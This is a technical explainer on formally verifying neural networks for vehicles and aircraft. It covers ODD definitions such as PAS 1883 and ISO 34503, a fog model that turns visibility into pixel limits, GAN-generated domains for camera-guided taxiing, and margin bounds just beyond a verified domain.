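ForMuLA includes a check that each part, or subspace, of the ODD contains enough data. According to Stefani and colleagues, engineers can plan the examples with design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing which combinations to try, or with Latin hypercube sampling. For ten samples, Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into ten intervals and places one sample in each. Like the diagonal points in the previous section, these samples cover each parameter's range but few combinations of values.

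In the case study, the project applied this check only to mission patterns combined with operating environments. Stefani and colleagues object that the project sets no size for the subspaces and no numerical measure of success. They also point out that sampling gives coverage only on average, whereas EASA's wording implies that nothing is missing.

The same data can appear to cover the ODD or leave gaps in it, depending on the size of the subspaces. Suppose there are 600 recordings, spread evenly over three mission patterns and two environments. Each of the six subspaces contains 100 recordings, which looks like enough. If the engineers also distinguish four flight phases and five levels of wear, there are 120 subspaces with an average of five recordings each, and those for severe wear may well be empty.

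Measuring coverage by the space around each sample still involves this choice. Stefani and colleagues discuss a method that draws a sphere around every sample, and report that the measured coverage depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%.

### Proofs over wider regions

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that already included the Collins estimator as a benchmark. In 2026, the estimator's stability and monotonicity properties were still local. The 2023 turbofan study also checks "global" robustness, where "global" refers to 100 consecutive time steps rather than every input in the engine's operating range.

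Whole-range claims are much more common for networks with few inputs. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition uses artificial networks with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and every property applies to the entire square. Cofer expects the first networks approved for highly critical functions to have few sensor inputs, with clear minimum and maximum values.

One way to extend this approach to life estimators is to replace the large network with a simpler model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) presents an estimator with 13 inputs and 411 rules. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning a condition such as "high temperature" can be partly true. Splitting the range of each input into five equal parts would create 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, boxes to check. The fuzzy tree may not need these boxes, because its output follows polynomial formulas that a solver can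 handle exactly across the whole range.

The design should make it possible to prove four properties, including that the estimate stays within set limits and that it responds monotonically. The researchers did not run a solver, and all four properties remain unproved. The monotonicity argument depends on how the model builds its output from cumulative sums, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary network. A third property concerns the point at which estimated damage counts as the end of the engine's life. Even a proof of this property would not cover a failure that leaves no trace in the 13 inputs.

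## Fog on the road: from a list of driving conditions to limits on pixels

The bearing-life network receives measurements, so engineers can at least put limits on each one. A road camera supplies pixel values, but a car's operational design domain describes roads, weather and traffic. Fog is one of the few such conditions that a simple formula can translate into pixels.

### How engineers write a road ODD

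*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which BSI published as PAS 1883, arranges driving conditions in a tree. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard on the same subject, has very similar headings. Both apply mainly to level 3 and level 4 automation, in which the system does all the driving within its ODD.

The British tree has three main branches:

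| Branch | Attributes | Some of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed and temporary road structures | School zones, lane width, mini-roundabouts, tunnels, road works |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Rainfall, fog, smoke, height of the sun, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic, subject vehicle | Traffic density, ambulances, animals, the vehicle's own speed |

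Some entries have numeric limits. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that, although developers may choose other classes. Snow is light if visibility exceeds 1 km, moderate between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy below 0.5 km. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night less than 1 lux.

Khastgir lists fog under particulates without dividing it into classes, and recommends measuring it by the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the light in a parallel beam falls to 5% of its original value.

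The sample ODDs in PAS 1883 show how easily a written domain can be inexact. One allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is 2 mm. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of at most 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 m. Another sample describes the Capri Project's off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, once as a checklist and once as text. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text allows them without a depth limit. The text also limits rain to 10 mm per hour, which is in the heavy class, so replacing the number with "heavy rain" would allow five times as much. Neither version mentions fog, so it is unclear whether the vehicle may drive in it.

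Even a precise rainfall limit depends on how the rain is measured. Khastgir requires developers to state the time and area over which they average rainfall, and warns that rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than that average.

Many ODDs are not boxes either, because one limit depends on another. In an example from PAS 1883, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A single box covering both cases would also include driving at 70 mph in rain, so a verifier would need two boxes, one for each kind of weather.

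ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which people expect the vehicle to drive. For example, a shuttle designed for visibility of at least 200 m might serve a coastal town where fog sometimes reduces visibility to 80 m. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will list everything that can occur there, so it stresses an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

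### The input space in ISO/PAS 8800

These documents describe the domain of a whole driving system. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, addresses the learned component inside that system. Its subclause 9.5.3 covers refining the definition of the component's "input space". According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), that definition is among the recommended starting points for deriving AI safety requirements.

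*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that detects road signs and divides the network's input space in two. The semantic input space is the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, written as an ODD in the ISO 34503 format. The syntactic input space is the format and other characteristics of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution. Jama Software (2025), adapting a table from the specification, traces the semantic input space to a clause of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when nothing in the system has failed.

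Neither the syntactic nor the semantic definition is a verified domain. Random noise of the right size and format satisfies the syntactic definition, and the semantic condition "visibility of at least 200 m" doesn't specify pixel values.

If the component meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, the specification requires its developers to tell the developers of the surrounding system. As in EASA's guidance, the surrounding system then has to handle the rest of the input space, or its developers have to narrow the ODD.

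One of Hawkins's requirements is that the network detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 m. Unlike the properties in earlier sections, this requirement permits failures. A developer could try to prove correct detection for each test frame throughout a range of fog, then count the frames for which the proof succeeds. But if every sign appears in the same number of frames, the network could miss one of every 20 signs in all of that sign's frames and still reach 95%. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many detections the vehicle needs for each sign, which would expose such a failure.

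ISO/PAS 8800 may change soon. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, and the catalogue lists two proposed successors, parts 1 and 2, as abandoned.

### Three routes from the road to the network

PAS 1883 arranges attributes by what they are in the world. For a proof, it matters more how they affect the network's input:

| Route | Typical attributes | What a verifier can vary |
|---|---|---|
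| Directly, as an input variable | Own speed, position | The number itself |
| Through a physical image model | Fog, brightness, camera tilt on a slope | A parameter in a formula that generates the image |
| Only through examples | Road works, animals, ambulances, fallen leaves | Nothing that describes the whole condition |

How a driving condition affects a network's input depends on the network's design. Some networks receive the car's speed as an input, but a camera-only detector doesn't. A condition can also affect the input in more than one way. If a network receives a rain sensor's reading along with the camera image, rain changes both, and limiting the reading to 10 mm per hour doesn't limit how much the pixels change. A proof that varied the reading but kept a photograph taken in dry weather would cover a situation that hardly ever occurs.

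Road works are difficult because a site may have cones, barriers, signs, diggers or workers in any arrangement, and no short list of numbers can generate every arrangement. An engineer can vary the brightness of one photograph of road works, but a proof over those images covers only changes in brightness at that site. Engineers still need test data to assess the network on the ODD entry "road works".

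### From visibility to pixel values

Fog changes an image in two ways. It removes some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and it scatters daylight into the camera from the air in between. Let J be the object's pixel value in clear air, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and A the value of the fog itself. If a share t of the object's light gets through, the pixel becomes:

x = J·t + A·(1 − t)

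The share falls exponentially with distance d:

t = exp(−β·d)

The extinction coefficient β measures how quickly the fog removes light. The meteorological optical range V is the distance at which 5% of the light remains, so exp(−β·V) = 0.05 and β = ln(20)/V, or about 3.0/V.

For a pedestrian in a dark coat 50 m away, with J = 0.2, A = 0.8 and a visibility of 200 m, β is 0.015 per metre and t is exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. The coat's pixel value changes from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.53, or about 0.52. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is an increase of about 81 levels.

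The next table adds a wall with J = 0.4, right behind the pedestrian:

| Visibility | Share of light, t | Coat, 0 to 255 | Difference between wall and coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 51 | 51 |
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 72 | 44 |
| 500 m | 0.74 | 91 | 38 |
| 200 m | 0.47 | 132 | 24 |
| 100 m | 0.22 | 170 | 11 |
| 50 m | 0.05 | 196 | 3 |

These shifts are far larger than those the usual local proofs cover. The CIFAR-10 benchmark in the first section allowed each pixel to change by up to two levels. For the coat, a two-level limit covers only visibility above about 11 km, which is not fog.

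A sign's contrast in fog depends on its distance as much as on the visibility. At 80 m, the distance in Hawkins's stop-sign requirement, the sign keeps 30% of its contrast when visibility is 200 m and 9% when it is 100 m. A developer therefore can't choose the ODD's visibility limit separately from the distance at which the network has to detect an object.

### Why a box is too large

With the scene and A fixed, every image with visibility of at least 200 m depends only on β, which lies between 0 and 0.015. As β rises, all the pixels change together, so the possible images form a curve in pixel space. Because the coat and the wall are at the same distance, their pixel values follow a straight line from (0.2, 0.4) in clear air to about (0.516, 0.611) at 200 m.

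The smallest box around this line also contains impossible images, as it did for the bright spot sliding across two pixels. In the box, the coat's brightness can range from 0.2 to 0.516 and the wall's from 0.4 to 0.611, independently of each other. The box therefore includes (0.516, 0.4), where thick fog covers the coat and none covers the wall beside it. This makes the coat brighter than the wall, which no uniform fog could do.

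Suppose a very small detector calculates:

n = max(0, wall − coat) − 0.05

The detector reports a pedestrian if n is above 0. In the modelled fog, the wall is always brighter than the coat by 0.2·t, which is at least 0.095, so n never falls below 0.045 and the detector works throughout the range. But at (0.516, 0.4), n is −0.05, and a verifier given the box will correctly return this point as a counterexample. The detector fails on about a fifth of the box, but none of those failures can occur in the modelled fog.

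A more precise verifier would give the same answer, because the claim about the box is false. The engineer has to change D.

The problem is worse for real images. A 640 by 480 colour image has 921,600 values, and each can vary independently within the box. The box therefore includes images with a different amount of fog on every pixel, some of which could hide a pedestrian or make one appear where nobody is standing. Splitting the box into smaller ones doesn't help, because some of them still contain the impossible images.

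### Verifying along the visibility range

As with the bright spot, the remedy is to limit the parameter instead of the pixels. Engineers add a layer that calculates the image from β or t and feeds it to the network, and the verifier treats the two as one network. An image change controlled by a parameter with a real-world meaning is called a semantic perturbation. The verified domain is then a short interval of β or t instead of a box in 921,600 dimensions.

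For the small detector, the coat is 0.8 − 0.6·t and the wall is 0.8 − 0.4·t. The wall minus the coat is 0.2·t, so the combined network is n = max(0, 0.2·t) − 0.05. Even simple interval arithmetic proves that n is at least about 0.045 for t from 0.473 to 1.

Scenes with objects at several distances need more care because t falls at a different rate for each distance. If the wall is moved back to 100 m, its share of light becomes t², where t is the share for the coat, and the contrast between them is 0.6·t − 0.4·t². This is 0.20 in clear air, about 0.225 at a visibility of 520 m and 0.19 at 200 m. The contrast rises at first because the fog brightens the distant wall faster than the nearby coat. Testing only the clearest and foggiest images would miss the highest contrast, where a network could misbehave.

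A verifier that works with straight lines can handle these curves by enclosing each one between two parallel lines. For the coat at 50 m, over the whole range from clear air to 200 m visibility, the lines are about 7.5 grey levels apart, whereas the box let the coat vary by 81 levels independently of the other pixels. Dividing the range of β into four equal parts reduces the largest gap to about 0.6 levels, because the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the interval's length. An equally dark object at 200 m needs four parts to reduce the largest gap to 7.5 levels, so distant scenery requires finer division.

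Brightness is even easier to model. If a factor a scales the light and the camera cuts off everything above white, the pixel value is min(1, a·J). This equals a·J − max(0, a·J − 1), so an ordinary ReLU layer can reproduce the cut-off exactly. However, the lux limits in PAS 1883 don't determine a, because cameras adjust their exposure and may produce equally bright images of two scenes with very different illumination.

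Each additional condition multiplies the number of proofs. If an engineer divides fog, brightness, fog colour and two camera angles into ten parts each, one photograph needs 100,000 proofs. Checking each condition separately takes only 50, but it leaves out the combined weather effects that Khastgir advises developers to consider.

Each of these proofs also starts from a photograph, so a thousand clear photographs give a thousand curves, each valid for one scene with fog added. For each scene, a proof along the whole visibility range replaces scattered tests in fog, but the scenes are still a sample, as the bearing recordings were.

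### When the camera moves

Geometric perturbations move the contents of an image instead of changing their brightness. Rotation is the standard example, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses a photograph of a car turned by up to 5 degrees. Like fog, rotation has one parameter, the angle, but its effect on a pixel is less regular. A pixel's value may jump from dark to light and back as an edge passes over it.

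The number of parts needed depends on the image size. Rotating an image 1,000 pixels wide by 5 degrees moves a point at its side edge by about 44 pixels. Keeping that movement below one pixel within each part requires dividing the range from −5 to 5 degrees into about 88 parts. For an image 32 pixels wide, three are enough. A result on small benchmark images is therefore a poor guide to the amount of computation needed for a vehicle's camera.

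Computing the view from a camera moved forward or sideways also requires the distance to every object, since near objects shift more than distant ones. Like the higher view of a face, the new view may show things that the photograph doesn't contain, such as a child behind a parked van.

### Learning the changes from pairs of photographs

No simple formula describes how rain changes a street, with its reflections, spray and drops on the lens. A learned perturbation set replaces the formula with a second neural network g. It takes a photograph x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered version of x. The method has four steps:

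1. Engineers collect pairs of photographs of the same scene, for example dry and wet.
2. They train g so that, for each pair, some small z turns the first photograph into something close to the second.
3. They choose a radius r large enough to reproduce nearly all of a separate set of pairs.
4. A verifier checks the property for every image g(x, z) in which the length of z is at most r.

The domain is then {g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}. Each image in it still starts from a real photograph, unlike the generated images in the next section.

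The proof holds for every input in this set, but engineers have to use a sample to estimate how well the set matches real rain. If 300 independent pairs all fall within the chosen radius, they can be 95% confident that the set misses no more than about 1% of similar pairs. This estimate doesn't apply to pairs from another city or from night-time.

If the best match differs from the real wet photograph by up to six levels in some pixels, the real photograph lies outside the set. The engineers can allow six extra levels around every generated image, but that brings back a box in which pixels vary independently, three times as wide in each direction as the one in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Like this box, a larger r may admit images that never occur and so cause needless failures. The verifier also has to analyse g together with the original network.

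Engineers can read a physical formula's assumptions and test them one by one, which is an advantage over a learned set, whose assumptions are hidden in the choice of pairs and the training.

### What the fog formula leaves out

The formula describes amounts of light, but most cameras brighten dark tones when they store an image, roughly by raising the light value to the power 1/2.2. If 0.2 and 0.8 are stored values, the calculation has to convert them to light, mix them and convert the result back. The coat then comes to about 0.61 instead of 0.52. Skipping the conversion therefore causes an error of about 24 levels, which is much larger than many proofs allow.

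In Hawkins's example, software in the vehicle may even out light levels, remove noise and resize the image before the network receives it. If the software subtracts the average brightness and rescales the contrast, it can largely undo fog when everything in the scene is at the same distance. But at 200 m visibility, this roughly doubles the noise on an object 50 m away, because restoring the contrast means dividing by 0.47. A proof that adds fog after this processing covers images the network never receives.

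Fog is rarely perfectly uniform. A bank of fog may hide the road beyond 60 m and leave everything nearer almost clear, in which case a single β for the whole scene is wrong. At night, A also varies across the scene, because headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them. Light that scatters several times also blurs outlines, whereas the formula only reduces their contrast.

In real fog, roads may also be damp, drivers switch on their lights, and water collects on the lens. Adding fog to a sunny photograph leaves sharp shadows on the road. Engineers therefore still need real foggy photographs, which they can use to measure how much the formula's images differ from what the camera records.

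Other sensors need different models of fog. Khastgir points out that visibility relates to human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths. Fog's effect on other sensors depends on their wavelength and on the size and composition of the particles. A visibility limit of 200 m is therefore not enough to determine how well an infrared sensor or a radar will work.

The vehicle has to estimate the visibility to stay within the limit. PAS 1883 requires it to monitor the conditions in its ODD but leaves the details of monitoring out of scope. If its estimate can be 25% too high, the true visibility may be only 160 m when the reading is 200 m. The coat at 50 m then brightens by 93 levels instead of 81, so the engineers have to extend the proof to 160 m or make the vehicle stop using the network when the reading falls below 250 m.

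## Camera-guided taxiing: generated images as the domain

Every image in the fog proofs starts from a photograph. For aircraft taxiing, researchers have instead trained a network to generate the whole image from the aircraft's position. One proof can then cover a range of positions rather than a single scene, and the verified domain consists entirely of generated images.

### The taxiing task

Boeing's experimental taxiing system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes its neural network, TaxiNet. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between its nose and the line. A controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

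Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked with a much smaller network for the same task. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) Their aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing, taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport. The controller sets the steering angle φ from the estimated offset p, in metres, and the estimated heading error θ, in degrees:

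φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 m to the right and pointing straight ahead, φ is −3.7 degrees. At this speed, the aircraft then turns back towards the line at about 3.7 degrees per second.

The operational design domain is easy to write down in these two variables, for example as offsets of up to 10 m and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. But the network receives 128 pixel values, and the same offset and heading error can produce many images, depending on the light, the tyre marks and how far along the runway the aircraft is.

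### Training the generator

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with offsets of up to 11 m and heading errors of up to 30 degrees. All came from one 200-metre stretch of the runway. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels, the format the controller's network expects.

They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from the real ones and a generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish. The generator takes four inputs: the offset, the heading error and two latent variables, which are numbers with no assigned meaning that let the image vary while the offset and heading error stay the same. The researchers intended the latent variables to capture differences along the runway, such as whether a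 dash of the centre line is in view.

Most verifiers couldn't handle this generator's layers, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to copy its images. They also tried training a simple generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only views between the dashes. This common failure, called mode collapse, occurs when a generator learns only a small part of the variety in its training data.

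### From images to reachable positions

The verification has four steps:

1. Join the generator to the controller's network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
2. Divide the ranges of offset and heading error into 128 intervals each. This gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and 0.47 degrees high.
3. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all positions in the cell and all latent values from −0.8 to 0.8.
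4. Use these limits to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach, one time step after another, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for collision avoidance.

For step 4, the researchers use a simple model of the aircraft's motion, where v is its speed, L is the 5 m between its front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step:

p′ = p + v·Δt·sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

Suppose a cell covers headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, and the steering angle can be anywhere from −4 to −3 degrees for one second. The heading ends up between about −4 and −2.5 degrees, which overlaps four heading intervals. The researchers count every position in the cells this range touches as reachable, so the calculated set is larger than the true one.

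The aircraft provably stays on the runway, within 10 m of the centre line, from any offset inside those limits if its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. For example, at an offset of 9.9 m and a heading 10 degrees outwards, it moves sideways at 0.87 metres per second and crosses the edge almost immediately.

They also calculated where the aircraft could go starting from offsets of up to 10 m and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centre and stopped changing.

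### What the proof covers

If G is the generator, s the aircraft's state (offset and heading) and z the pair of latent values, the verified domain is:

**D = {G(s, z) : s in the state range, z in [−0.8, 0.8]²}**

For each cell, the verifier proves that every image in the corresponding part of D produces a steering angle within the calculated limits. The guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway follows from these limits and the motion model, which assumes constant speed and no wind or skidding. The latent values may change freely at every step, so the guarantee also covers image sequences that no real runway would produce, such as a dash that appears and vanishes at random.

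The latent limits were originally −1 and 1. After their first verification results, the researchers noticed that the generator often produced artefacts near these limits, so they cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent combinations by area. They report that this did not significantly worsen the match with the training images. Excluding images that no camera would record is reasonable, but a manufacturer who trimmed a domain after seeing the results would need to show that the cut removed no realistic images.

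### How close the real images are

Katz and colleagues expected that the generator would almost never reproduce a training image exactly, so they used a verification tool to find the generated image closest to each training image. They measured distance as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. What they call recall is the share of training images whose closest generated image is within a chosen maximum distance.

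The generator that copied the GAN came much closer to the training images than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match, for a position near the limits of the state range, showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The controller's network made similarly noisy estimates on real and generated images, and simulated paths from nine starting positions looked alike whichever kind of image was used.

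These checks support the generator, but they don't extend the proof to the real images. Even a small distance can matter, since a distance of 1 spread evenly over 128 pixels changes each by about 23 grey levels out of 255. The researchers could cover the real images with a gradient bound like the one Cofer suggests for the space between samples, but they would have to widen every steering range before calculating the reachable cells. They leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

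### What the generator leaves out

The main objection to this method is that the domain excludes any image the generator can't produce. A generator with four inputs can reach at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of images. If no training image shows a raindrop on the lens or another aircraft on the runway, probably no latent value produces one. An ODD that excludes rain states that exclusion, but no document lists the images a generator can't produce.

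The collapsed generator shows how this could happen. A verifier could have proved the same properties with it, perhaps more easily, without processing any image that showed a centre-line dash. The recall measure revealed the problem because the training images do contain dashes. It can't reveal conditions missing from both the generated and the training images. Katz and colleagues leave several extensions to future work, including other weather conditions and times of day.

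They accept that their guarantees are only as strong as the generator, and propose recall as a measure of its quality. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) also accept that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that the method provides analysis beyond simulations and tests. This is a fair defence of the method as an addition to testing.

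### Following several steps at once

Cai and colleagues kept the generator and improved the calculation of reachable cells. The original method combines the extreme headings in a cell with the extreme steering angles, even if no single position produces both. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step, so the errors accumulate. The new method tracks which steering angles go with which positions and can join two control steps into one large network before rounding.

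| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region | Time until the region stops changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | 22 s |
| One step at a time | 40 | 383 | 22 s |
| Two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 26 s |

Katz and colleagues reported 16 seconds for the original method, rather than 22, with the same grid and starting states. Cai and colleagues do not explain the difference.

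The extra precision can determine whether a proof succeeds. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could show that the aircraft stays on the runway from offsets of up to 9 m. However, analysing all the cells took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for the one-step method. The two-step method also adds no images to the domain, because it uses the same generator and latent limits.

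### Latent variables with a physical meaning

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer (one of the 2021 researchers) and Barrett pointed out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that a box of noise values in a GAN does not correspond to a clear range of conditions. For example, nobody can tell what a latent value of 0.8 means for the light or the view.

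Their generator instead takes physical quantities, such as lighting, with an interval for each. For every training image, the simulator records these quantities and the aircraft's or vehicle's state, and the generator learns to reproduce the image from these values. A reader can then see which conditions the domain includes, as with the visibility range in the fog proofs, and can notice if one, such as rain, is missing. Collecting such data with a real camera would be harder, because someone would have to measure the conditions for each image.

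On taxiing images kept out of training, the new generator's typical pixel error was 0.0320, compared with 0.0407 for the similarly sized 2021 generator. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing verification with the new generator. They tested their verification method on a car's emergency braking system, dividing its distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

With an older greyscale GAN, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. But that GAN's images scored only 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical. Their own colour generator scored 0.823, and with it they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. The complete result therefore applies to the less faithful images. They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a type that is easier to verify, and they acknowledge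 that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a real camera.

### Replacing the camera and network with error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues studied the full TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Their analysis replaces both the camera and the network with a table of error rates, so they don't need to generate images.

They built the table from 11,108 images supplied by their industry partner. In 7,035 of these, the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. TaxiNet classified 67.5% of those images correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right. The researchers combined these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 m from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps.

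The result is a probability, not a proof for every image in a set. The researchers state that it depends on the images being representative and on conditions staying the same. The model also draws the error at each step independently, so three wrong "left" estimates in a row have a probability of 0.304³, or about 3%. But if a shadow across the taxiway causes the error, the next few images will probably cause it too.

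This table can also omit possible errors. TaxiNet never mistook an aircraft pointing left for one pointing right in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. If the images were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but ignored errors that never occurred in their data.

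A single table can also hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. An equal mixture would give about 73%, which is far from the accuracy in either condition. They therefore build a separate table for each condition and combine the results. If the chance of an error is 1% on a bright stretch and at most 3% on a dark stretch that follows, the total chance is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 4%. They also derive limits that hold for any order of bright and dark stretches, but an expert first has to list the conditions and supply images for each.

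### Deriving what the network must get right

Verification can also start from the safety requirement and work backwards. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) remove the camera and network from the model and allow the position estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They then trace back from the unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates could lead there. The sequences that cannot lead there form the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network that keeps the aircraft safe.

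In their simplest model, offset and heading each have three ranges. Suppose the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m to the right and pointing more than 11.66 degrees further right. The derived requirement accepts three estimates:

- near the centre and pointing right
- on the right and pointing straight
- on the right and pointing right

Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is correct. Requiring the exact position would therefore reject a network for harmless errors.

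The derived assumptions stay small as the model becomes more detailed. With 101 ranges for the offset, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301. Researchers at Boeing, the industry partner, use the derived requirements to help specify what the network has to do.

This method supplies the property P of a verified claim but not the domain D. The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption, and suggest using the assumption for testing and as a runtime monitor. Because the aircraft doesn't know its true position, the monitor's version refers only to the estimates and is therefore stricter than necessary. With measured error rates, the probability that TaxiNet violates this version at some point approaches 1 as the taxi run gets longer. A monitor that followed this rule would eventually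 interrupt a long run, even though a violation doesn't mean that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

### Runway images during landing

For landing, researchers have many more runway images but still few proofs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assurance of a neural network often consists mainly of testing it on data kept out of training. Such data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they are likely to have the same gaps.

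*LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for landing systems, mentions one exception: Kouvaros and colleagues formally verified networks that locate key points in an image to work out the aircraft's position. The paper also notes that studies of camera-based landing typically use proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe their ODD in detail. Outsiders therefore have little chance of finding out which conditions are missing.

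*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) returns to altering existing images. A homography is a formula for how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, so it suits runways, which are nearly flat. The researchers trained a network to recognise whether a runway is visible, using images from the LARD dataset shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels so that verifiers could handle them.

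To separate the two classes clearly, they counted a runway as visible if it filled more than 25 pixels and as absent if it filled less than one, and they excluded images in between. An aircraft on approach has to pass through that excluded range as the runway grows in view. They also started their proofs only from images that the network had classified correctly.

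## What a network does just outside the verified domain

In service, a network may receive inputs just outside D, such as the runway images that the landing proofs left out, or a frame in fog slightly thicker than the declared limit. A proof over D doesn't show what the network does with them. With more information about the network, engineers can sometimes show that the property holds beyond D, and how far.

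### How far a margin reaches

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin g(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the network labels x correctly when g(x) is positive. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) expresses robustness as the requirement that the smallest margin in the region be positive.

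Suppose that g is at least m everywhere in D, and that in some neighbourhood of D it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Take a point x outside D, and let y be a point in D at distance d from it. Then:

g(x) ≥ g(y) − L·d ≥ m − L·d

The right-hand side is positive whenever d is less than m/L, so the property holds at every such x. The straight path from y to x has to stay inside the neighbourhood, because L limits the change only there.

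If m is 0.6 and L is 12, the property is guaranteed to hold up to 0.05 beyond D. With pixel values from 0 to 1, and distance measured as the largest change in any pixel, that is nearly 13 grey levels out of 255. At a distance of 0.03, the margin is still at least 0.24. At 0.06 the formula gives −0.12, so the bound no longer guarantees the property, though the network may still satisfy it. The bound is exact for the two small networks in the first section. Both have a margin of 1, and their slopes of 5 and 0.1 give distances of 0.2 and 10, which is where they fail.

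The margin of a ReLU network can't jump at the edge of D, because the output is a continuous function of the input and the edge is defined only in the robustness claim. Beyond the edge, the margin shrinks continuously, whether quickly or slowly, but the label changes abruptly when the margin reaches 0. A braking system that acts only on the label therefore can't detect a drop in the margin from 0.6 to 0.01.

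The bound also assumes that the correct answer stays the same outside D. This is reasonable for images that differ only slightly from a photograph of a stop sign. But in collision avoidance, the correct advisory may change from "climb" to "descend" just past the boundary, and a network that kept the same output there would be wrong.

### Why a verdict is not enough

A verdict of "true" establishes only that the margin is above 0 throughout D. The smallest margin could be 0.6 or 0.0001. With L at 12, a smallest margin of 0.0001 would extend the property less than 0.00001 beyond D.

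Many verifiers calculate a usable m while reaching a verdict. In the branch-and-bound method that Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier computes a lower bound for each subproblem on the margin by which the outputs satisfy the property, then uses only the bound's sign. If all the bounds are positive, the lowest is a valid m. It may be far below the true minimum, because the verifier stops splitting a subproblem once its bound is positive.

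*TorchLean* (2026) shows another way to get m, from bounds on the individual scores. If the correct class scores at least 2.1 throughout D and no other class scores more than 1.5, the margin is at least 0.6.

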